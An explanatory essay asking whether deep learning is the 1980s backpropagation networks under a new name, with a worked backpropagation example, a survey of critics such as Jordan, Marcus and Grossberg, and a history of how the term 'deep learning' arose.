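# Is deep learning new, or is it the backpropagation networks of the 1980s under another name?

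## How does a neural network learn by backpropagation?

Since about 2006, researchers have used the name "deep learning" for training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Training uses examples to set the numbers inside the function, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Researchers almost always train networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each of those numbers contributes to the network's error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Nature*, 1986) made backpropagation widely known. It is a special case of an older technique for computing derivatives, as Baydin and Pearlmutter note in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014).

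Since about 2012, critics have argued that deep learning is the backpropagation networks of the 1980s under a new name, with the same strengths and weaknesses. We call this the repackaging argument. The journalist James Somers made part of it in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), where he wrote that "deep learning is backprop". How significant that claim is depends on what backpropagation does, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

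### Units, layers and the error

Each unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training changes only these.

The classic choice of curve is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which stays close to 0 for very negative sums, rises smoothly, and levels off near 1 for large positive ones. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* explains that if a unit jumped abruptly from 0 to 1 instead, a tiny change in one weight could flip its output and disrupt everything downstream, making it impossible to improve the network gradually. The curve also has to bend because, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in *Deep Learning*, a stack of units that only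 computed weighted sums would collapse into a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

A layer is a group of units that work in parallel on numbers from the previous layer. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers between them are hidden layers. Depth is the number of successive layers between the input and the output. The training examples specify the right output for each input but not the right values for the hidden units, so training determines what those units represent.

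One of the 1986 networks is small enough to understand completely. Rumelhart and his co-authors gave it rows of six binary digits and trained it to report whether each row was symmetrical about its middle. No single digit carries any evidence about symmetry, so adding up evidence from the inputs cannot work, and the network needed its two hidden units. Training produced a solution that nobody had designed. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row could cancel. With a symmetrical row, both hidden units stayed off and the output unit came on. With any other row, one hidden unit came on and suppressed the output unit.

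Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Rumelhart and his co-authors used half the squared difference between the actual output y and the target t, summed over all output units and examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − t)²

The squared difference is more useful for training than a count of wrong answers because it responds to every small change to a weight. Most such changes leave the count unchanged, as Nielsen observes, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight.

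### Gradient descent

Suppose one weight increases slightly while all the others stay put. The rate at which the error then rises or falls is the slope of the error for that weight, written ∂E/∂w. The list of these slopes, one for each parameter, is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that most reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Training lowers a weight if its slope is positive and raises it if its slope is negative. The size of the change is proportional to the steepness of the slope and to η, the learning rate. The learning rate has to be small because the slope only describes how the error changes near the current weights, and a large step can increase the error.

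Each pass of the symmetry network's training went through all 64 possible rows, added up the slopes, and changed the weights once. Training took 1,425 passes. With more data, using every example for each change becomes wasteful, so the usual practice is to estimate the gradient from a small random batch, since a rough direction downhill is good enough. In Nielsen's example of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, estimating the gradient from ten images is 6,000 times faster than computing it from all of them.

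Training is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error. It can stop at a local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the error. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their procedure, but reported that it very rarely mattered. They had encountered poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections provided ways around them.

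### The backward pass

Gradient descent needs the slopes, and the obvious way to find one is to nudge a weight, run the network again and see how far the error moved. Nielsen calculates in *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for each training example. Backpropagation finds all million slopes with one run forward and one pass backward, which together take roughly as much computation as two forward runs. In general, for W parameters, the work grows as W² if one nudges each weight but only as W with backpropagation, as Christopher Bishop explains in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of the 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. This difference makes it feasible to compute the slopes for a network of billions of parameters.

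Backpropagation saves computation by using the chain rule of calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which a affects c is the product of the two rates. A weight in an early layer affects the error only through the unit it feeds, and that unit affects the error only through the units above it. So the algorithm can use the slopes for one layer to calculate the slopes for the layer below, without retracing every path to the output.

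In symbols, let zⱼ be the sum arriving at unit j and aⱼ the unit's output. The forward run computes, layer by layer,

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ + bⱼ  and  aⱼ = σ(zⱼ)

where i runs over the units in the layer below, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias. Now let δⱼ be the slope of the error with respect to zⱼ, and let σ′ be the steepness of the curve at the point where the unit is sitting. For a unit in the output layer, with the half-squared error,

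δⱼ = (aⱼ − tⱼ) × σ′(zⱼ)

For a unit in any earlier layer,

δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

where k runs over the units in the layer above. This is the step that gives the procedure its name. The δ's of one layer travel back down the same connections that carried the signals up, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, and their sum gives the δ's of the layer below. The slope for each weight is then a simple product,

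∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ × aᵢ

and the slope for the bias is δⱼ itself. The same formulas serve for two layers or two hundred, although each sigmoid layer multiplies in a σ′ of at most a quarter, which caused trouble in networks with many layers.

### One update, worked through

The smallest network with a hidden layer is enough to show how this works. The one used here has one input, one hidden sigmoid unit, one output unit that passes on its weighted input unchanged, and no biases. The input is 1, the weight from the input to the hidden unit is w₁ = 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is w₂ = 0.8, the target is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5.

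First, in the forward pass, the hidden unit receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and outputs σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. The network's output is 0.8 × 0.622 ≈ 0.498, about half the target of 1, and the error is ½ × (0.498 − 1)² ≈ 0.126.

The backward pass starts at the output unit, which has no curve, so its σ′ is 1 and its δ is 0.498 − 1 = −0.502. The slope for w₂ is this δ times the hidden unit's output, −0.502 × 0.622 ≈ −0.312. The hidden unit's δ is the output unit's δ times w₂ times the steepness of the hidden unit's sigmoid. That steepness is the sigmoid's output times one minus its output, here 0.622 × 0.378 ≈ 0.235, so the hidden unit's δ is 0.235 × 0.8 × (−0.502) ≈ −0.094. The input is 1, so the slope for w₁ is also −0.094.

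Both slopes are negative, so both weights should grow:

w₂ = 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.312 ≈ 0.956

w₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.094 ≈ 0.547

The backward pass used the old value of w₂ throughout, because the weights change only after all the slopes have been computed. With the new weights, the output is about 0.606 and the error is about 0.078, down from 0.126. A second update, done the same way, brings the output to about 0.696 and the error to 0.046.

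Nudging a weight gives an independent check on the backward pass, and Bishop recommends it for testing software. Raising w₁ alone from 0.50 to 0.51 in the original network lowers the error by about 0.00094. Dividing that change by the nudge of 0.01 gives a slope of −0.094, the same figure the backward pass gave.

### What backpropagation leaves open

In the example, the backward pass produced only two slopes, −0.312 and −0.094. Somebody had to decide beforehand how many units there were, how they connected, what data went in and what counted as error, and then decide afterwards what to do with the slopes.

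People have long used the word "backpropagation" more loosely than this. Bishop lists three uses in the technical literature: a type of layered network, the training of such a network by gradient descent on squared error, and the computation of derivatives alone. Bishop uses the word only for the last, as do Goodfellow and colleagues, who write that people often mistake backpropagation for the entire learning algorithm. The distinction already mattered in practice in the 1990s, when, according to Reed and Marks in *Neural Smithing* (1999), it was not uncommon to hear of networks that used backpropagation to compute the gradient and a quite different method to change the weights.

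Two systems can both use backpropagation in the narrow sense and still be very different. The table compares the symmetry network with a language model that the company Arcee AI and its partners described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

| Left open by backpropagation | Symmetry network, 1986 | Trinity Large, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of units | Six inputs, two hidden units, one output | Many layers with attention and a "mixture of experts" |
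| Size | 17 parameters | 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them in use for any one token |
| Data | 64 rows of six digits | 17 trillion tokens |
| Error measure | Half the squared difference | Cross-entropy |
| Rule for turning gradients into updates | Gradient descent with momentum | Muon |

A token is a word or a piece of one. Attention lets the network use other tokens in the text when it processes each one. A mixture of experts is a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. Cross-entropy, the usual error measure for language models, is higher when the network gave a lower probability to the token that came next.

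The update rule is the least visible of the five and is still changing. Even the 1986 paper had two versions, the plain rule above and one with momentum, which added a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Adam, for years the standard choice, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Muon works on a whole table of weights at once and evens out the size of the step across directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports using Muon for most of the network, because it converged faster and more stably, and a variant of Adam for the rest. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported splitting some of the attention weights into groups and applying Muon to each group separately, which worked better than applying it to all of them together.

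None of this refutes the critics. Momentum, Adam and Muon all start from the gradient and go roughly downhill, so someone who thinks deep learning is old can fairly call them refinements of one idea. Rumelhart and colleagues also knew that their choices were optional. They wrote that almost any smooth curve would do for the units, and they showed how to apply the procedure to networks with loops. But the table does show that we can't infer that two systems share a weakness just because both use backpropagation, since the weakness may come from the data, the size or the arrangement of units.

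The repackaging argument combines three claims, and each needs separate support because any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that "deep learning" is a new name for work that was already going on under an older one. The second is that today's networks learn in essentially the same way as the backpropagation networks of the 1980s. The third is that today's networks do well and badly at the same things as those earlier networks.

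## Who says deep learning is an old method under a new name, and what exactly do they claim?

People who call deep learning an old method mean different things by it, and some do not mean it as a criticism. The best-known version of the claim came from a statistician who liked the new name.

### The name

Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, quotes Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, as calling deep learning "largely a rebranding of neural networks". Jordan was a doctoral student when David Rumelhart began exploring backpropagation. He first dated neural networks to the 1980s, then corrected this to the 1960s and said that a new wave seems to come every 20 years. He also said that the main success of the current wave is the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and that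 it already existed in the previous wave.

Three weeks earlier, Jordan had said he was happy with the rebranding, so this may not be the accusation it sounds like on its own. He said so in a Reddit answer reproduced in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*. Engineers in other fields build complex systems out of pipelines and layers, and to him "deep" just meant layering. He hoped that researchers would go on to build layered systems from parts other than "neurons", and that their vocabulary would become even drier.

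Jordan objected mainly to talk about the brain. He told Gomes that it was false to say deep learning drew on an understanding of how brains work. A single unit computes the same thing as logistic regression, a statistical procedure that dates from the 1950s and had nothing to do with neurons. He also thought that backpropagation succeeded because it departed from the brain. When he was a student, researchers avoided anything that a brain could not do. Then Rumelhart dropped that restriction and, as Jordan recalled on Reddit, "suddenly the systems became much more powerful".

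So Jordan did not criticize the method for being old. He did see a problem in people still seeing neuroscience behind the networks, as they had in the previous wave, but that is not a weakness of the networks themselves.

The blogger daemonmaker (2014) replied within weeks that "rebranding" was inaccurate, using a definition from a textbook that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were then writing. It defines deep learning as learning several levels of representation that correspond to different levels of abstraction. Neural networks do this well, but nobody had shown that only neural networks could. On this view, deep learning names a goal, and neural networks are the preferred way to reach it.

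That is a reasonable point about the definition, but it is weak as history, because one of the people who adopted the name agrees with Jordan. In a 2026 conversation with Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, said that he and his colleagues had "rebranded" their approach because neural networks had become a subject of mockery. He said they also wanted to broaden its scope a little, to any complex learning machine with several nonlinear steps, but that there was "nothing more deep than that" in the name.

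### The method

James Somers thought that deep learning was much the same method as the backpropagation networks of the 1980s. In a 2017 article for MIT Technology Review, he quoted the psychologist Jon Cohen, who said that all of deep learning rests on backpropagation, "literally everything". Because this central idea was more than 30 years old, Somers suggested that the boom of the 2010s might be the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. Progress might level off if researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation.

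The conclusion doesn't follow from the age of the idea. A field can keep using backpropagation and still change everything that backpropagation doesn't specify. Somers also weakens his own case when he says that 26 years passed before there was enough computing power to fulfill the promise of the 1986 paper. If a method can produce little for 26 years and then a great deal, its age is a poor guide to how much more it can produce.

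Jordan dates the method earlier still. In a conversation with Stephen Hanson, a Rutgers University psychologist who also knew Rumelhart, he said that Rumelhart had reinvented the chain rule, and that control theorists had worked out the same mathematics in the 1960s without any interest in the brain (Hanson 2021, *What is AI?*). He made a similar point about DeepMind's game-playing programs, saying that the algorithms already existed before the company ran them on massive hardware. He called the results a "parlour trick", though he regarded the company's work on protein folding as good science. Hanson replied that Rumelhart had reached the method differently, while trying to work out how a parallel system could learn to map inputs to outputs.

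If Jordan is right about control theory, the backpropagation networks of the 1980s were also partly a rediscovery. He still considers them a great improvement, so it is hard to see why rediscovery should count against deep learning.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, also complains about neglected predecessors, but mostly ones that are not neural networks. Around 2016 he wrote in his online notebook *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), which he was still updating in 2026, that the new excitement about neural networks went along with "forgetting earlier results, techniques, and baselines". A baseline is a simpler or older method that a new one ought to beat.

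Shalizi's example is representing words as points in a space, so that words that tend to occur together lie close together. He has heard graduate students and young professors credit this idea to a 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues, although a statistical technique called latent semantic indexing did it in the 1980s. He allows that the newer method may work better for a given purpose, but he wants its users to argue that it does.

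Shalizi also wonders what would happen if somebody gave a large language model's computing resources to a much older kind of model, such as one that learns a probabilistic grammar or one built on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The experiment would help separate what the network contributes from what the resources contribute. He admits that part of his reaction may be sour grapes, since deep learning took over at about the time he got tenure.

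### The weaknesses

Stephen Grossberg, of Boston University, makes the most sweeping version of the argument. In 1976 he introduced a rival theory of learning, Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART). An ART network compares each input with the categories it has already learned. If the input matches one well enough, the network refines that category. Otherwise, it creates a new one. Backpropagation instead learns from the mismatch between the output and the target, and each correction changes weights that the network also uses for everything else it has learned.

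In 1988 Grossberg published a list of 17 differences between ART and backpropagation. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020) restates the list and applies it to deep learning. The criticism he stresses most is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it learns something new. He attributes it to shared weights and the lack of any mechanism that protects old learning while it is still useful.

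A related charge is that backpropagation has to learn slowly, because if it corrected each error completely at once, a single new example could overwrite much of what the network had learned. Grossberg also objects that the backward pass reuses the weights of the forward connections, which he calls weight transport. He sees no natural pathway that could carry this information to where the learning happens.

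Researchers have tried to repair some of these faults. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, for instance, slowed learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Grossberg replies that their method needs outside supervision and calculations over whole batches of data. He compares such repairs to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system to make it fit better. He attributes deep learning's success to very fast computers and huge databases, which in his view eased the old problems without solving them.

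The 17 "computational problems" in the 2020 article were listed in 1988 as differences from Grossberg's own theory, and not all of them are problems for everyone. Forgetting is a problem by anyone's standards, but other items are problems mainly for someone who wants a network to learn as an animal does. Grossberg objects, for example, that backpropagation learns offline and that somebody has to impose a measure of error from outside. A company that trains a language model in a data centre may not mind either. Grossberg also objects that the learning is supervised, meaning that a teacher has to supply the right answers. That describes the classic networks better than it describes language models, which learn to predict the next token and so get the right answers from the text itself.

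Grossberg (2025), in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, extends the charge to large language models. He writes that deep learning is unreliable because it can forget and untrustworthy because nobody can explain its predictions, and he counts both among the 17 problems. However, no entry in his 2020 list of those problems mentions explanation.

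His explanation for deep learning's success has also changed. He still mentions databases and fast computers, but now says it succeeds mainly because many of its applications are problems "that any reasonable model can handle". This claim is bolder because it implies that a different kind of model would have done about as well. Shalizi's proposed experiment would be one way to test it.

The psychologist Gary Marcus also thinks an old weakness has survived, but his case is narrower. His *Deep Learning* (2018) lists ten concerns, and the one he ties most directly to the 1980s is about sentence structure. A sentence can have clauses inside clauses, but the networks of the time treated it as a sequence of words. Marcus notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised similar concerns about an earlier breed of networks in 1988, and that he predicted in 2001 that recurrent networks, which read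 a sentence one word at a time, would struggle with unfamiliar structures.

He then cites a 2017 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found that recurrent networks did well when the test cases were similar to the training cases but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. Most language models now use a different design, the Transformer, so the experiment can't settle whether the weakness persists.

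Marcus and Grossberg also disagree about what causes deep learning's problems and how to fix them. Grossberg blames the learning procedure and wants to replace it, while Marcus thinks the fault is that the networks represent what they learn as flat lists of features. Marcus wrote that deep learning was not likely to disappear, "nor should it", and he wants to supplement it with other techniques.

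### Two senses of "not deep"

A critic who says there is nothing deep about deep learning may mean that the idea is not new, or that the networks do not learn deep concepts. Marcus means the latter. He grants that the general idea of training networks with several layers was old, and says that more computing power and data had made it practical for the first time. He objects that people take "deep" to describe the concepts a network has learned, when it describes the architecture, which has many hidden layers where earlier networks had one.

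Marcus's example is a DeepMind system that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. According to the commentary on a widely shared video, the system realised after 240 minutes of training that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious later found that a more efficient successor failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems had no real concept of a wall or a paddle, and had only learned what to do in a narrow range of situations.

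The two complaints need different evidence. We have to look at the history of the field to find out whether the idea is new. To find out whether a network has learned a concept, we have to change the task and see if it still performs well, as the Vicarious researchers did. Neither answer settles the other, because a method of any age might learn deep concepts or only surface patterns.

Somers made both complaints in the same article, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Along with the history of backpropagation, he described a program that correctly captioned a picture of doughnuts but captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. The mistake shows how little the program understood, and it would show the same thing if researchers had invented backpropagation only a year before he wrote.

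Supporters of deep learning have used the word "deep" in both ways too. For LeCun and Jordan it refers only to layers. In the textbook definition that daemonmaker quoted, it also refers to levels of abstraction, which is much closer to what Marcus denies.

### Who claims what

The table shows where each critic stands on the three claims that make up the repackaging argument.

| Critic | Is it a new name for earlier work? | Is the method essentially the same? | Are the strengths and weaknesses the same? |
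|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Yes, and he welcomes the name | Largely | Does not claim this |
| Somers | Not his concern | Yes | Lists weaknesses, but does not compare them with those of the 1980s |
| Marcus | Not his concern | Grants that the general idea is old | Yes, for sentence structure in particular |
| Grossberg | Treats the two as one approach | Yes | The weaknesses are the same, and computers and data explain the success |
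| Shalizi | Calls deep learning a revival of neural networks | Traces some of its ideas to older statistics | No, he thinks the new wave has revealed important new phenomena |

Only Grossberg comes close to making the whole argument. Jordan and Somers provide most of the support for the claims about the name and the method, but neither shows that today's networks have the weaknesses of the 1980s networks.

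### What size changed

Hanson accepts nearly everything the critics say about the method. *What is AI?* (Hanson, 2022) records a second conversation, with Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper. Hanson told him that if he had travelled from the 1980s to around 2010, he would have thought that the new work "just looks like backpropagation to me. In huge networks". He mentioned two novelties of the period that would not have changed his mind: ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum and otherwise pass the sum on unchanged, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

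Hanson was surprised that networks so large worked at all. Statisticians traditionally wanted a model to have fewer parameters than data points. A model with more could fit the noise in the training examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones. He said that by this reasoning a network with billions of weights can't work, "but it does."

Hinton agreed it was strange that the same network that can memorise completely random answers will, when the answers are real, find the structure in the data and generalise well. He had tried an extreme case, with a ratio of parameters to data based on the human brain. He estimated that a person has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and fixes their eyes on something about 10 billion times in a lifetime, which gives at least 10,000 synapses per fixation. At the same ratio, a network that learns from 60,000 images of handwritten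 digits would need roughly half a billion parameters. Hinton trained one of about that size, and it worked.

His explanation was that a large network quickly gets all the training examples right, and then stops learning before it can do any harm. But he didn't think this was a complete explanation. Later in the conversation he said it would be very nice to understand why big networks pick out the real regularities.

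Hanson had put the same puzzle to Jordan the year before, and Jordan said it bothered him less. He compared neural networks to the nearest-neighbour method, which answers a new question by looking up the most similar stored example. He said that with enough data, that method would also find patterns that nobody understood. Shalizi counts this ability to generalise among the three important phenomena that the new wave has revealed, but he too thinks it is unclear how far the ability is special to neural networks.

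Jordan's comparison is a fair warning against treating the puzzle as proof that networks are unique, but it doesn't make the puzzle old. Rumelhart and his co-authors noticed in 1986 that a few extra connections helped a network avoid getting stuck during training. That is a much weaker claim than saying a network with far more parameters than examples should do well on new cases.

Grossberg believes that Hinton has lost faith in backpropagation. In 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and favoured throwing it all away and starting again. Grossberg suggests this was because its core problems remained unsolved. In the conversation with Hanson, Hinton gave a different reason. He doubts that the brain uses backpropagation because backpropagation is too good at packing information into a small number of parameters. A few billion are enough to translate moderately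 well between 50 languages, and he reckoned that the brain has that many synapses in a few cubic millimetres. The brain has plenty of synapses but little experience, so it has the different problem of learning as much as it can from each experience.

Hinton also told Hanson why he did not expect interest in neural networks to collapse again. In earlier decades they had only a few practical uses, such as reading postcodes and the amounts on cheques, but now "they really work". That is a good reply to anyone who says the strengths of neural networks have not changed since the 1980s, but it does not address Grossberg's charges about forgetting and explanation, because a network can be very useful and still have both faults.

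## How did neural networks come to be called deep learning?

LeCun has said that he and his colleagues rebranded their approach because neural networks were being mocked. There is good evidence of this mockery, at least among the researchers who decided which papers got published. But Hinton first used the name "deep learning" for a method that could train many layers without backpropagation, so it probably didn't begin as a new name for the backpropagation networks of the 1980s.

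### Out of fashion

Cosma Shalizi recalls watching the decline from the outside in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc*. When he was an undergraduate in the early 1990s, the press gave the impression that Hinton and his students were going to take over the world. He then saw neural networks "virtually disappearing" from the proceedings of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), the conference named after them. When he first taught data mining, in 2008, he felt very old-fashioned for including neural networks, and he dropped them the next year.

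In their social history of the field, *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières date the worst years for neural networks to 1995–2007. Conferences refused papers, results stayed limited, and only the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A computer vision researcher told them that nobody could publish a paper on neural networks until about 2010. The researcher recalled that when LeCun came to his laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to eat with him, and people had to make an effort to do it. LeCun would tell them that his ten-layer network did as well as their own methods, which gave them little reason to switch.

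Their own methods were mostly support-vector machines, which appeared in 1992. In its simplest form, a support-vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. These machines did very well on small data sets. They were also mathematically attractive because their error surface is convex, or shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads to the bottom. A neural network's error surface isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. One French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that for years reviewers objected to every submission because neural networks weren't convex.

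LeCun called this attitude "convexitis". When NIPS turned down the group's papers in 2007, they organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. LeCun gave a talk at the meeting called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He presented results in which neural networks beat support-vector machines, and argued that researchers were too attached to guarantees that only simpler models could offer.

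These are mostly the memories of people who won in the end, but LeCun's account is less one-sided than one might expect. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection from a 2014 question-and-answer session, he says that it was very difficult to get papers on convolutional networks into the main computer vision conferences until 2013. He also admits that the networks' results on the standard tests of the time were "OK but not great", which he blames on the tests supplying very few images to train on.

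The decline was also narrower than the stories suggest. Cardon and colleagues counted citations and found that research on neural networks overtook symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols, in the mid-1990s, just as the decline was beginning. Neural networks could still have been declining within machine learning, because the comparison leaves out support-vector machines, their main rivals there. It also covers every field of science, so it includes engineers and chemists who used a small network as a tool. And because Cardon and colleagues collected the papers in 2018, the counts for older work may include citations it received after the revival.

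Thomas Haigh, who writes about the history of AI, remembers the mid-1990s as a good time for neural networks. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls interviewing the AI group at Manchester University as a student in 1994. Its professor thought that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", the most recent being neural networks. Two years later, the company NCR built LeCun and Bengio's digit-reading network into its cheque-reading machines. Haigh still agrees that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Terry Sejnowski, who worked with Hinton in the early 1980s and is president of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, went further, telling Hanson that the so-called winter was really a "neural network spring".

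Neural networks remained in use and even made money. They lost their standing mainly in machine learning and computer vision, the fields whose researchers LeCun and his colleagues most wanted to convince.

### Two earlier uses of the phrase

Cardon and colleagues write that Hinton coined the term "deep learning" in 2006, but other people had used it before.

Dechter (1986), in *Learning While Searching in Constraint-Satisfaction-Problems*, used the term "deep learning" for something unrelated to neural networks. Suppose a program is drawing up a school timetable and, after placing thirty lessons, finds that the next one won't fit anywhere. It has to go back and change an earlier choice, and it will waste less time later if it records why it got stuck. Dechter distinguished between shallow and deep ways of doing this. In deep learning, the program works out the smallest set of choices that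 caused the problem, such as giving the only laboratory to two other lessons. This can take considerable work, but it made the search perform better in most of Dechter's experiments, according to a passage quoted in *Who first coined the term deep learning*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site. The phrase is older still, according to the same discussion.

Igor Aizenberg and colleagues introduced the term "deep learning" to neural networks in 2000, according to LIMSWiki's article *Deep learning*. They were writing about Boolean threshold neurons, whose output jumps from one value to another, so ordinary backpropagation can't train them.

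Neither use can be credited as the origin of the modern name, but both show that "deep learning" didn't begin as a label for backpropagation. The use that caught on didn't begin that way either.

### What the name referred to in 2006

The word "deep" appealed to neural network researchers partly because it implied that support-vector machines were shallow. LeCun describes a support-vector machine as one layer that compares the input with stored training examples, followed by one layer that adds up the results. More data can make it wider, but not deeper. Cardon and colleagues say that the neural network researchers used this contrast to shift the debate from convexity, where they were bound to lose, to whether depth was better than width. Bengio and LeCun made the case for depth in 2007, claiming that shallow methods become unmanageable as data become more plentiful and more complicated.

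Researchers needed a way to train deep networks before they could benefit from depth. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh offered one in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). Their procedure trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom, rather than adjusting all the layers together as the 1986 procedure does. It doesn't need the correct answers for its training examples until it reaches the top.

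Its building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units. Each visible unit has a connection to each hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer, which is the restriction. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and chance plays a part in which. If vᵢ is a visible unit, hⱼ is a hidden unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and cᵢ and bⱼ are their biases, then the probabilities that they come on are

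P(hⱼ = 1) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ vᵢ)  and  P(vᵢ = 1) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid curve. The same weights work in both directions, so the hidden units can respond to an image and can also produce one.

Training makes use of this. The machine takes a real image, and the hidden units respond to it. The machine then tries to reconstruct the image from their response alone, and the hidden units respond again, this time to the reconstruction. Each weight then changes according to the rule

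change in wᵢⱼ = η × (vᵢhⱼ for the real image − vᵢhⱼ for the reconstruction)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for the real image, so that their product is 1, but the pixel is missing from the reconstruction, so that the product there is 0. The weight between them goes up by η, and that hidden unit becomes more likely to restore the pixel next time. If the reconstruction contains a pixel that wasn't in the image, the weights between that pixel and the active hidden units tend to go down. Once the reconstructions have the same patterns as the real images, the increases and decreases cancel out on average and the weights settle.

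The procedure then freezes these weights and trains a second machine in the same way to reconstruct the responses of the first machine's hidden units. A third machine can learn from the second, and so on. Each layer learns patterns among those found by the layer below.

In the 2006 rule, the change to a weight depends only on the two layers it connects, whereas in backpropagation it depends on a δ passed down from the output. Each layer could therefore learn something useful before anyone tried to train the whole network, which got around the difficulty of training many layers with backpropagation. Even the final adjustment of the whole stack in the 2006 paper used a version of another procedure, wake-sleep, although researchers soon used backpropagation for that stage.

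The idea had roots in the 1980s. Hinton and Sejnowski developed Boltzmann machines early in that decade, and for a time Hinton preferred them to backpropagation. He told Mitchell that he had been a co-author of the books in which Rumelhart and James McClelland presented their work on neural networks, but dropped out at the last minute because he had decided that backpropagation, the main subject of the books, was "a silly idea" and that Boltzmann machines were the future. He now calls that a mistake. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he described Boltzmann machines as "a great idea that never worked that well".

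Training one level at a time wasn't entirely new either. An old version of Wikipedia's article *Artificial neural network* credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with doing it in 1992, with backpropagation as the final stage. But deep learning in 2006 was not just the backpropagation of the 1980s, because it added this level-by-level training.

### The method went and the name stayed

By 2014 the critic would have had a much better case. LeCun said that year that early results with unsupervised methods, which learn without labels, had revived interest in the field, but he conceded that the recent practical successes with images and speech "all use purely supervised backprop", mostly in convolutional networks. Larger datasets and faster computers had made the unsupervised first stage unnecessary for most purposes, though it still helped when labelled examples were scarce, as in his laboratory's work on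 pedestrian detection.

The most famous of those successes came in the ImageNet competition of 2012. Systems had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a system's five best guesses. Hinton told Mitchell that the best vision systems had been levelling off at an error rate of about 25%. He and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network, now called AlexNet, whose error rate was 15% or 16%, depending on how one counts.

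Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom, on two graphics processors that Hinton had bought for him. Its main design principle was convolution, which LeCun had used in the 1980s to read handwritten postcodes. Hinton mentions several additions, including dropout, which improved the result by about one percentage point, and ReLUs in place of sigmoids. LeCun had also realised that a network like this could win, and tried to persuade the students and postdocs in his lab to enter, but they all declined.

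Hinton says some of his strongest opponents looked at the result and admitted he had been right. One of them, Andrew Zisserman, switched to neural networks, and within about a year his group was building better ones than Hinton's.

The computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed described an exchange at the October 2012 conference where Krizhevsky presented the network. According to the researcher, Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same", and that they had won all the competitions.

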